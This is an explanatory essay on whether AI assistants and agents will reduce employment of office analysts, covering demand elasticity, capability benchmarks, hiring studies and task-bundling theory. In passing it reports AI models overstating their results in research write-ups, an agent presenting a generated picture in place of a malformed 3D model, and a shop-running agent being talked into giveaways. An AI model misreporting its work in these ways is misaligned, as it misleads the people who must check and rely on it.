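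A better objection is that the company cannot easily cut one job just because 20 analysts each save two hours a week. The saved time comes a few minutes at a time, scattered through the week, and each analyst still has 38 hours of work. To cut one analyst, the manager must divide that person's 38 hours among the other 19, giving each two more hours.

If 20 analysts each save two hours a week, the total equals one 40-hour job, but the analyst who leaves may have been the only one who understood the Asian market or whom a particular client trusted. If the other 19 each had to spend an extra hour a week keeping up with unfamiliar work, they would each need to work 41 hours, and the saving would no longer cover the lost job. A company that employs 20 analysts to cope with the end of the financial year may also need all of them that week, even if they have time to spare in August. A team of five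 would save only ten hours a week, a quarter of a job, so the company could reduce staffing only if someone wanted to work part-time. The remaining tasks also tend to expand when others disappear, as Gans argues.

These obstacles matter less to a large employer. If AI saves each analyst two hours a week, a bank with 2,000 analysts saves 4,000 hours, the equivalent of 100 full-time jobs. The bank also has several people who know each market, and it can reorganise whole departments instead of dividing one person's work into 19 parts.

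Large firms can also more easily pay for AI that needs customising. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, added fixed costs to the economic theory of automation. Training a model for a particular task costs about the same whether it replaces an hour of work a day or a thousand, so a firm that does the task often has more reason to automate it. They applied the theory to computer vision, software that interprets images, and projected that by 2035 automation would reach 23 per cent of American firms, which would account for 60 per cent of employment because large employers adopt first. Differences in scale explained about 63 per cent of the variation in AI's advantage across tasks.

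"Scale" here means the amount of work over which a firm spreads a fixed cost, not the growth in demand that might save the analysts' jobs. The result applies less directly to email assistants. As MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment* explains, the up-front cost comes from adapting a model to a firm's own use, and a small firm can subscribe to an email assistant without doing that. But reorganising a team has a fixed cost too. A manager may find it worthwhile to redraw everyone's responsibilities to save 100 salaries, but not to save one.

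Employers can avoid much of that trouble by waiting for people to leave. If two of the 20 analysts resign in an average year, the manager can fill one vacancy and leave the other open. The team reaches 19 within a year without dismissing anyone, and the manager needs no plan for pooling the saved hours. If the remaining 19 can't cope, the manager can still fill the post. At one unfilled vacancy a year, the team would take five years to shrink to 15, the number it would need after a 25 per cent saving. With both left open, it would take two and a half years.

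A growing company may not lose any analysts. Suppose it has 20 and its workload rises by 5 per cent, so that without AI it would need 21. With the assistant it needs 19.95, so the manager never advertises the extra job. The company still has 20 analysts, one fewer than it would have had without AI, and the loss falls on the applicant it would have hired.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) compares reduced hiring with layoffs in a simulated labour market. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people had work. Reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the lost jobs and layoffs for 8.6, partly because most laid-off workers found work again. At an elasticity of 2, layoffs accounted for the larger share. At an elasticity of 4 or above, unemployment rose by less than one point because firms created enough new positions.

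At an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises under the simple formula but falls in the simulation. A likely reason is that the simulated AI fills whole positions and ends up doing about a third of all the work. It resembles a team of agents more than an email assistant, so the simulation is better evidence of how firms shed jobs than of how many jobs such an assistant would eliminate.

### Furman's team of ten

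Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, has estimated how far AI could shrink a team of analysts he once led. From 2013 to early 2017 he chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president and has about 35 staff. In an October 2026 interview for Irwin's *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026), he said that, given a choice between 20 staff who had or were working towards doctorates and the AI systems of the day, he "would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems".

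After many former colleagues objected, Furman explained himself in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He believes most of what the council did under him "could now be done by about ten people". AI would do most of the analysis and writing. The ten people would direct it, seek ideas and challenges from other economists, attend meetings, and talk to Congress and the press. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the figure as a judgement of what AI can do, not a proposal to cut staff.

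The estimate holds the council's output fixed, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0. Furman treats what the council should do in future as a separate and more important question. If he is right about AI, 35 people could produce three and a half times as much analysis as before, so the number of jobs depends on whether the White House would use the extra analysis. Mulligan's experience suggests that officials ask for more when research gets faster, but a president has limited time to read memos.

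Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, doubts that AI could do so much of the work. Irwin quotes him as saying that officials want to know how new data fit the president's agenda, and that this takes an ability to read the room. Furman partly agrees. He thinks AI could not replace the chair, who spends most of the day with other people. He also expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, to be safer than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions. But as a junior member there in the 1990s, Furman mostly tracked data, wrote memos and drafted reports for the Council of Economic Advisers, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 per cent of that job.

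Furman is therefore describing AI that does much more than handle email. If AI saved each of the council's 35 staff two hours in a 40-hour week and the amount of work stayed the same, the council would still need about 33 people. For ten people to be enough, AI would have to save each of the 35 almost 29 hours a week, which is possible only if it does most of the analysis.

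## Whether language models are still limited to routine tasks

Like Furman, many people who expect AI to displace professionals think it can already do expert analysis. They therefore reject the first condition of the argument about assistants, that language models do not do the expert part of the job. If a model can also clean the data, build the forecast and explain the result, analysts have little valuable work left to do in the hours they save.

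### The forecasts of Amodei and Suleyman

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of this kind in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and others do at a computer.

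Amodei's forecast was about jobs and Suleyman's was about tasks, so one could be right and the other wrong. If AI did most of an accountant's tasks and lower prices led clients to buy far more accounting, Suleyman would be right and accountants might still have work. Both men lead businesses that sell AI, which gives them a reason to talk up its abilities.

Neither forecast period has ended. The early end of Amodei's range passed in May 2026, and in October Berger still judged AI's average effect on the labour market to be very small. Suleyman's period ends between February and August 2027, and models would have to improve a great deal by then for his forecast to come true. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's latest model, lists scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 53.9 per cent, and Fable 5.2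 scored 51.4 per cent, up from 31.4 per cent for Fable 5.1.

### How long a task models can finish

Some of the clearest evidence of progress comes from software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

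Twenty-seven hours is about two thirds of an analyst's working week, so models can clearly do more than draft email. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most office work, since many stand alone and have a well-defined goal (METR, 2026). An analyst's monthly report may take less than 27 hours, but a newcomer could not write it without learning which of the company's databases to trust.

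The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were off by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

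The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some points on METR's scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models have since kept improving on the harder part of the scale.

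### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio, data analysis and web development. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good.

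When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Two other leading models scored about half that on the same index, according to Anthropic, with 21.3 per cent for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

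An agent with a pass rate of only 41.3 per cent can still save a lot of labour. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take a person ten hours, or 1,000 hours in total. It gives them all to the agent, spends an hour checking each result, uses the good ones and redoes the others from scratch. Checking takes 100 hours and redoing the 59 or so failures takes about 590, so the firm saves about 310 hours.

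| Agent | Share of projects that pass | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 1,075 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 1,017 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 942 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 687 |

Below a pass rate of 10 per cent, checking the agent's work takes more time than the agent saves, so a sensible firm would not use it. At 41.3 per cent, the firm saves 31 per cent of its labour, about six times what the email assistant saves each analyst. If demand stayed the same, a team of 20 would shrink to about 14. This threshold may be one reason AI could improve for a year with little effect on employment and then affect it quickly.

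The example depends on how easily people can spot bad work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. A reviewer who looks only at the finished picture, or only at the chart in a sales report, could also pass bad work. On the other hand, the example assumes that failed work is useless, but a professional might repair some of it in less than ten hours.

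The index does not measure how long a project an agent can handle. Models were no less successful on projects that took professionals longer. They still failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's 27-hour figure for software therefore cannot be applied to work in general. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most of an employee's work, because the client has already written down what they want.

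GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025, is closer to office work. Models produce documents and other work products, and a panel compares them with those of human professionals without knowing which are which. For a later version, GDPval-AA v2, the software company Vellum lists 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,824 for Claude Opus 5. These points rank the models against each other but don't show how often their work matches a professional's.

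### Expert work that is hard to check

In early 2025, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quoted a joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. A computer can check every step of a proof but can't check whether a trip suited the traveller.

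This difference matters because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. The method has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes a long time to judge, such as in choosing a new direction for research. Analysts do both kinds of work. A program can test whether the totals in a report match the database, but the company may not know for years whether it was right to leave the Asian market.

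METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

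Much professional work may be suitable for reinforcement learning. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) used language models to rate 17,951 tasks from the O*NET database on eight features, including whether a developer could verify the result and simulate the setting. Tasks that need a human body scored zero, and the others could score up to 100. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56, office and administrative support 53, and business and financial occupations 50. If reinforcement learning suited routine tasks much better than expert ones, one would expect office and administrative support to score well above business and financial occupations.

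The same task can score differently on the index in different jobs. A legal secretary drafts letters mostly from templates, while a chief executive's letter may affect the company's strategy. The index estimates what developers could train models to do, not what models do today or how many people employers will need.

Original research is the most demanding test of expert work, and agents have done poorly at it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July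 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Few analysts have to invent a new method, so models that fail at research could still succeed at a sales forecast. The evidence also covers only three research problems. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results in their write-ups, which is more relevant to ordinary offices. If a manager cannot trust an agent's account of its work, someone with enough expertise to find the errors has to check the work.

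Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that agents are less reliable than the benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. Both measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need. When the same models had to succeed four times out of five, instead of half the time, the estimated task length was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam's figures imply that models reliably finished work that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

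Twelve minutes is closer to the time it takes to write an email than to the time it takes to prepare a forecast. But Naam responds to several objections, including that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead. Staff at an AI company also give models unusually hard problems. The comparison is stronger evidence that agents need supervision than that they can do only short tasks.

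### Doing tasks and doing a job

A model that could do all of an analyst's tasks might still be unable to do the analyst's job. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* makes this case with the example of a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client decides to go to court. The lawyer has to drop the plan, choose a new strategy and keep the client's confidence. A list of tasks drawn up beforehand would not have included all of this. According to The Argument, AI completes tasks while people pursue goals, and workers should worry when AI can keep pursuing a goal as circumstances change.

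The article's main example is a vending machine that Anthropic let Claude run as a small business. Claude set prices, ordered stock and answered customers, but employees talked it into stocking tungsten cubes and giving away goods. The business lost money for months and became profitable only after Anthropic added a second AI as chief executive to supervise the first. Excessive refunds still got through.

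The Argument also cites APEX, a test of professional tasks. When the tasks were fixed lists of steps, the latest models in early 2026 completed 78 per cent of the law tasks and 64 per cent of the consulting tasks. When agents had to work across several applications and complicated files, the best succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent when given several tries. They failed most often because they lost track of the task as they changed the files.

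Those scores are out of date. The best result on the Remote Labor Index is now about ten times the 4.2 per cent scored by Opus 4.6, which was one of the leading models at the time. The distinction between tasks and jobs has held up better, particularly where it concerns learning. The experts Second Thoughts consulted in early 2025 thought one of the last barriers would be learning and remembering how a particular workplace operates. An analyst learns over several years which managers want detail and which regional figures always arrive late. An agent can use that knowledge only if somebody has written it down or the agent can work it out from the company's records.

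The Argument adds that companies are slow to hand whole processes to AI because they first have to describe those processes in detail and often have to reorganise.

These are good reasons to expect that companies will still employ analysts, but we can't infer from them how many. Suppose five analysts decide what the company needs to know, direct the agents and check their work. The company may then no longer need 20 analysts, even though the agents cannot do an analyst's job. The distinction between tasks and jobs is therefore a stronger reason to expect the occupation to survive than to expect the people in it to keep their jobs.

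### Hiring at companies exposed to agents

Tests of what AI can do cannot show whether employers hire fewer people because of it. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI agents affect hiring, and tried to separate that effect from the effect of AI use in general. If agents reduce hiring and other AI does not, that would be evidence that AI assistants leave jobs in place and that AI is no longer only an assistant.

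Borri and colleagues began with records from OpenRouter, a service through which customers send paid requests to more than 400 models. It handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The researchers classed tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to a software tool, such as to query a database or run code. The agentic share rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

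That share overstates how often people use agents. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, agent and coding work used two thirds of the tokens but made up only about a quarter of the requests, because each of those requests was five to six times as long as the others. Non-agentic use also grew almost sixfold over the year, while agentic use grew about 200-fold.

Few companies report how much they use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each company's exposure from its share price. If investors expect agents to affect a company's profits, its shares should react in weeks when the use of agents grows unusually fast. For each company they took 26 weeks of data and estimated this equation:

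share return = a + β × growth in agentic tokens + m × market return + unexplained part

Here a is a constant, m measures how strongly the company's shares follow the stock market, and β (beta) measures how strongly they follow growth in agentic use. Suppose the stock market is flat one week and agentic use grows 36 per cent faster than usual, which is a typical fluctuation. If a retailer's shares tend to rise by 0.5 per cent in such weeks and an insurer's tend to fall by 0.2 per cent, the retailer has the higher beta.

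This measure of exposure differs from the scores based on lists of tasks. A high beta suggests that investors regard the growth of agents as better news for that company than for others, but it doesn't show that the company uses agents. As a check, Borri and colleagues searched company filings for mentions of AI agents. About 5.5 per cent of companies mentioned them in a typical six months. The figure was 1.4 percentage points higher for companies whose beta was one standard deviation above average, which is higher than the beta of roughly five out of six companies.

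They then compared exposure with 34.8 million American job postings from 1,784 listed companies, dated between January 2022 and July 2026. For each company, they measured the change in the average number of postings from the previous three months to the following months. They allowed for the company's industry, size, profitability and recent share performance.

Companies with agent exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11 per cent lower growth in job postings over six months and 3.20 per cent lower over nine. But a company that expected to grow more slowly might have had both an unusual share price and fewer vacancies, even if agents had no effect. Borri and colleagues therefore also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0, a new version of Anthropic's coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's exposure at its level just before the release, so later changes in its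 share price could not affect the comparison.

| Job postings in the six months after the release | Difference in growth per standard deviation of agent exposure | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All postings | −4.73% | yes |
| Same occupation at different companies | −3.28% | yes |
| All postings, allowing for broad AI exposure | −4.15% | yes |
| Non-senior jobs, allowing for broad AI exposure | −4.54% | yes |
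| Senior jobs, allowing for broad AI exposure | −0.39% | no |
| Jobs asking for under six years' experience, allowing for broad AI exposure | −4.87% | yes |
| Jobs asking for six years or more, allowing for broad AI exposure | +1.49% | no |

For a company with the average 2,006 postings over six months, a difference of 4.15 per cent means about 82 fewer. From January 2024 until the release, postings at more and less exposed companies moved in much the same way. Afterwards, the more exposed companies posted relatively fewer jobs in every month from October 2025 to June 2026.

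Over nine months, job postings rose by 7.1 per cent in the least exposed quarter of companies and fell by 1.3 per cent in the most exposed quarter, so much of the difference came from growth at the less exposed companies. Advertised wages at exposed companies did not fall.

These results are somewhat reassuring for senior analysts, although the estimate for senior jobs is too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost 4 per cent. The "non-senior" category also covers far more than beginners. Postings for junior jobs fell by about 5 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure, which was not significantly more than the fall in a company's other postings. The study therefore suggests that hiring weakened below the senior level generally, and payroll records are better evidence on young workers.

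Borri and colleagues calculated broad AI exposure from total use, spending and the number of users. It had no significant link with a company's job postings over three or six months. There was a significant link over nine months, but it disappeared once they controlled for agent exposure. The scores by Eloundou and her colleagues and by Anthropic, averaged over the occupations a company was hiring for, did not reliably predict its postings either.

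The pattern across occupations makes it harder to attribute the fall in postings to agents. For each standard deviation of exposure, postings after the release fell by 2.27 per cent in management, business, science and the arts, 2.67 per cent in sales and office work, and 2.80 per cent in production and transport, even though agents cannot drive lorries or run production lines. The estimate was close to zero among technology and telecommunications companies, which are likely to adopt agents early. Exposed companies may have cut back on all hiring to pay for AI, or something else may have affected them from October 2025 onwards. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with a method that infers exposure from share prices.

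Job postings are also an imperfect guide to employment. If two of a company's 20 analysts usually leave each year and nobody leaves this year, the company advertises two fewer jobs and still employs 20 people. Postings could therefore fall because workers are staying in their jobs in a weak labour market. The fall could also be an early sign of displacement, since a company that plans to shrink by not replacing people who leave stops advertising before its headcount falls.

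The contrast between agents and broad AI use is weaker evidence about assistants than it appears. Total AI use includes agents, which accounted for most of it by the summer of 2026. In a companion paper, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) note that OpenRouter's customers probably include an unusually large share of developers and other sophisticated users. A company that gets an email assistant with its office software may not appear in the records at all.

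Borri and colleagues also measured exposure to non-agentic tokens alone, which is closer to assistant-level AI, and again found generally no significant link with hiring. But their method could miss a small effect. Their six-month estimate for broad AI use was a 0.4 per cent fall in postings, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1.8 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent. An assistant that saves two hours a week could reduce hiring by an amount within that range.

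## Whether routine work can be split from expert work

Even if AI handles only email and scheduling, the analysts' jobs are safe only if the same people keep doing both the routine work and the expert work. In the running example, each analyst spends five hours a week on email and scheduling, and the assistant saves two of them. If the company could pass the other three hours to lower-paid staff, it would free another 60 hours a week across the team of 20, equal to the working time of one and a half analysts.

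Many employers have already moved some routine office work into separate jobs. Booking meetings is a small part of an analyst's week but a large part of a secretary's, so the same AI assistant could eliminate the secretary's job while leaving the analyst's in place.

### Jobs that need their hardest task

Economists call the grouping of several tasks into one job "task bundling." Autor and Thompson base a theory of automation on it in *Expertise* (2025). They assume that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines do not, and so must be able to do the hardest one. Under this assumption, someone who writes good emails but cannot make a forecast cannot work as an analyst.

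The model ranks expert tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise they need. A worker with expertise e can do task t only if e is at least t. Machines take over the easier expert tasks first, up to a limit I that rises as technology improves. Every job also includes some tasks that need no training, such as greeting customers, and in the model people keep doing those.

Suppose the hardest task in one job requires expertise of 0.4 and the hardest in another requires 0.8. While machines can do tasks only up to 0.3, each job is open only to people with enough expertise. When the limit rises to 0.5, machines can do all the expert tasks in the first job. Anyone can now do the rest, so more people enter the occupation and its pay falls. The second job still requires expertise of 0.8, but machines do more of its simpler tasks, so its workers produce and earn more.

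To test this theory, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that worked for 303 American occupations. They took it from the words in official job descriptions, reasoning that people use a specialised term when it saves a long explanation. A word counts as expert if it is rare and most of its uses come from a few subjects. "Elasticity" qualifies because it appears mainly in economics, whereas "pernicious" is rare but turns up in law, medicine and novels alike. The underlying index is:

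word score = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is how often the word appears, adjusted for how widely its uses are spread across subjects. A ten-point difference in score means a tenfold difference in frequency. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that rarer words meant more expertise. They then averaged the scores of the words in each task, and averaged the task scores in each occupation.

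The expertise measure predicts pay, even among occupations whose workers have similar education. But it can miss expertise described in ordinary words, as when a physicist "devises procedures for physical testing of materials". It does worst for managers and executives, whose official task descriptions include phrases such as "improve efficiency". Within that group, occupations that score as more expert pay slightly less. This makes the results harder to apply to complex knowledge work, although comparing an occupation with its own past avoids some of the problem.

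### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. Their main example is a pair of clerical jobs that both lost routine work to computers:

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
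| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeeping clerks lost simpler work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the complicated reconciliations. Their pay rose 39 per cent while their number fell by almost a third. Stock clerks lost the hardest part of their job, tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their pay fell 13 per cent and their number almost tripled.

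The theory predicts the direction of all four changes but probably cannot explain their size. Employers would be unlikely to hire almost three times as many stock clerks in response to a 13 per cent fall in pay unless they also had far more stock to handle. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, their essay on the same research, Autor and Thompson mention the growth of Amazon, now the second-largest private employer in the United States.

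The pattern also appears across the 303 occupations. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its employment fell by about 5 per cent relative to other occupations. But changes that large were unusual. Clerical and administrative work as a whole became more expert by only about 0.03 standard deviations a decade, which implies a relative fall of 1.6 per cent, while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by nearly 10 per cent a decade. Unless bookkeeping changed far more than other clerical work, rising expertise explains only part of its decline.

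Autor and Thompson then tried to isolate the effect of automation. They calculated how expert each occupation would have become if it had lost every routine task it had in 1977, and checked whether this predicted later changes in pay and employment. It predicted pay well, but it predicted employment only after they dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and office machine operators. With those four included, the estimated effect on employment was close to zero and not statistically significant.

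This test also had to leave out typists, bank tellers and postal carriers, because all their listed tasks were routine and removing those tasks would have left nothing to measure. The results therefore apply to jobs that include some non-routine work, such as an analyst's, and are a poor guide to jobs that consist almost entirely of tasks an AI assistant takes over.

### Fewer qualified people or fewer jobs

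An analyst who hands over email and scheduling to AI is in a similar position to the bookkeeping clerk. The remaining work is more expert on average, so the theory predicts that the job will pay more and that a smaller share of people will qualify for it. Someone who writes excellent emails but mediocre forecasts might get a job that includes both, but would be a weaker candidate for one that is mostly forecasting.

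In the strict version of the model, automating email disqualifies no analysts, because they all already had to be able to forecast. The number of analysts stays the same, though it falls relative to occupations that automation has opened to everyone. Autor and Thompson find the larger effect in their data, where they had to measure a job's expertise by the average across its tasks instead of by the hardest one.

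Employment of analysts can fall, outright or relative to other occupations, because too few people qualify or because companies need less analysis. Pay seems to offer a way to tell which is happening. If too few people qualify, a company has trouble filling vacancies and raises its pay, which puts its current analysts in a stronger position. If it needs less analysis, some of its analysts may lose their jobs, and the rest have little reason to expect a raise.

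Rising pay is not conclusive evidence. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the bookkeeping figures could plausibly also be explained by productivity rising until employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. They exclude this from their model by assuming elastic demand. But a company needs only one set of accounts, so if software halves the work, a company with two clerks may keep the more skilled one and let the other go. Average pay then rises even if the remaining clerk never gets a raise. They tried to separate changes in who held a job from changes in what the same people earned, but their estimates were too imprecise to do so with confidence.

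In the same data, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. An occupation whose list of tasks grew by 10 per cent in a decade had about 14 per cent more employment, if the expertise of its tasks stayed the same. If AI takes over an analyst's email, the greater expertise of the remaining work would raise the analyst's pay, while the loss of tasks would lower it. Both changes would reduce employment, so the historical evidence is more reassuring about analysts' pay than about how many analysts will have jobs.

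Newer evidence is somewhat more encouraging for analysts. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of ways to measure exposure, describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. They found that automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses only where it removed the more expert part of the work. An email assistant removes the less expert part of an analyst's job. However, Autor and Thompson would expect employment to rise, not fall, when automation removes expert work, because the job becomes easier to enter. The newer study also has limited power to detect an effect because it compares only 39 countries.

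### Why some routine work is hard to hand over

Autor and Thompson suggest that employers bundle tasks because separating them often takes too much communication, though they do not model the reasons for bundling. Their example is expense claims. Keeping receipts and filling in forms takes little expertise, yet professionals usually do it themselves because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

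The same difficulty arises with an AI assistant. It can read the total on a restaurant bill and enter it in the form, but it may have no record of whether the dinner was with a client or an old friend. The analyst has to supply the reason for the dinner and check the claim, so part of the task stays in the job. If the analyst's calendar records the client's name, the analyst has less to add. A company can therefore separate more routine work from an analyst's job when more of the analyst's knowledge is written down.

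Professionals may also keep a routine task because they learn from it. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few of these tasks has little or no effect on output, because people still do some of them to stay good at the rest. For example, an analyst who reads clients' complaints may notice a problem in Asia before it shows up in the sales figures. That analyst might keep reading email that an assistant could summarise, and so save less than two hours.

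### Moving tasks between jobs

Autor and Thompson take the tasks in a job as given, but *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) treats them as an outcome of the labour market. In this theory, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an analyst who books meetings is paid an analyst's wage for simple work. A secretary would do it for less, but would first have to learn what the analyst already knows, such as which clients need an early meeting. Tasks are grouped into jobs in a way that balances the wages saved by splitting them against the extra work of sharing that knowledge.

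Suppose an analyst costs the company $60 an hour and a secretary costs $25. Booking one analyst's meetings takes two hours a week, plus any time the secretary spends catching up:

| Who books the meetings | Time per week | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 2 hours | $120 |
| Secretary who needs 4 hours to catch up | 6 hours | $150 |
| Secretary who needs 2 hours to catch up | 4 hours | $100 |
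| Analyst who checks an AI assistant's bookings | 20 minutes | $20, plus the software |

If a secretary needs four hours to catch up, the company leaves the analyst to book the meetings. If AI summarises the analyst's correspondence and cuts the catching-up to two hours, the company can save $20 a week by having a secretary book them, even though AI books none of them itself. Gans shows that AI can move work from one job to another in this way, in this case to secretaries, just by making context easier to pass on.

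An assistant that books the meetings itself has the opposite effect, because it makes the analyst the cheapest person to do the task. It works from the analyst's own calendar and messages, and the analyst only has to check the result. A company that had given this work to secretaries would move it back to the analysts. If 20 analysts each needed four hours of this work a week, the secretaries had been doing 80 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. The analysts would now spend about seven hours a week in total on checking, and the company would no longer need the secretaries for this work.

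Gans concludes that bundling tasks can protect the most senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Secretaries' jobs fit this pattern, and they are also easier to cut than analysts' jobs because the hours saved are already combined. When 20 analysts each save two hours, the manager has to combine those hours into one job before cutting it.

Whether automation splits a job depends on how much someone must know about the work to use the machine. If the machine has a standard interface, such as a calendar that anyone can send invitations to, a company can separate the automated task from the rest of the job. If only someone who knows the work can operate the machine, that person's job may instead take on more tasks. Gans also finds that firms save little by adjusting jobs after each small improvement in technology, so companies may leave job descriptions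 alone until a larger change makes reorganising worthwhile.

Professional jobs can divide too. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors. If AI reads the scans, the hospital could ask the radiologist to supervise the AI as well as advise, or hire a specialist to supervise it and have the radiologist only advise. The second arrangement rewards people who are very good at one thing, and a skill that once earned little could become someone's main source of pay. An email assistant leaves most of an analyst's job intact, so the employer has much less to rearrange. Gans's work is theoretical and does not show how often employers choose either arrangement.

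### Chains of steps

Whether a task is worth handing to AI can also depend on the tasks before and after it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps and call a run of consecutive steps done by AI a chain. A data scientist, for instance, defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps as a chain, the data scientist can check the draft report without checking the data and the analysis separately.

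The saving comes from checking the work once instead of after each step. Suppose AI gets the analysis and the report right in 80 per cent of attempts, and checking the report takes an hour. If the data scientist asks again and checks again after each failure, that averages 1.25 checks, or 75 minutes. Fetching the data by hand takes 30 minutes. AI can fetch them correctly 90 per cent of the time, but checking them separately would also take 30 minutes, or 33 on average with repeats, so this step, considered alone, should stay with the person.

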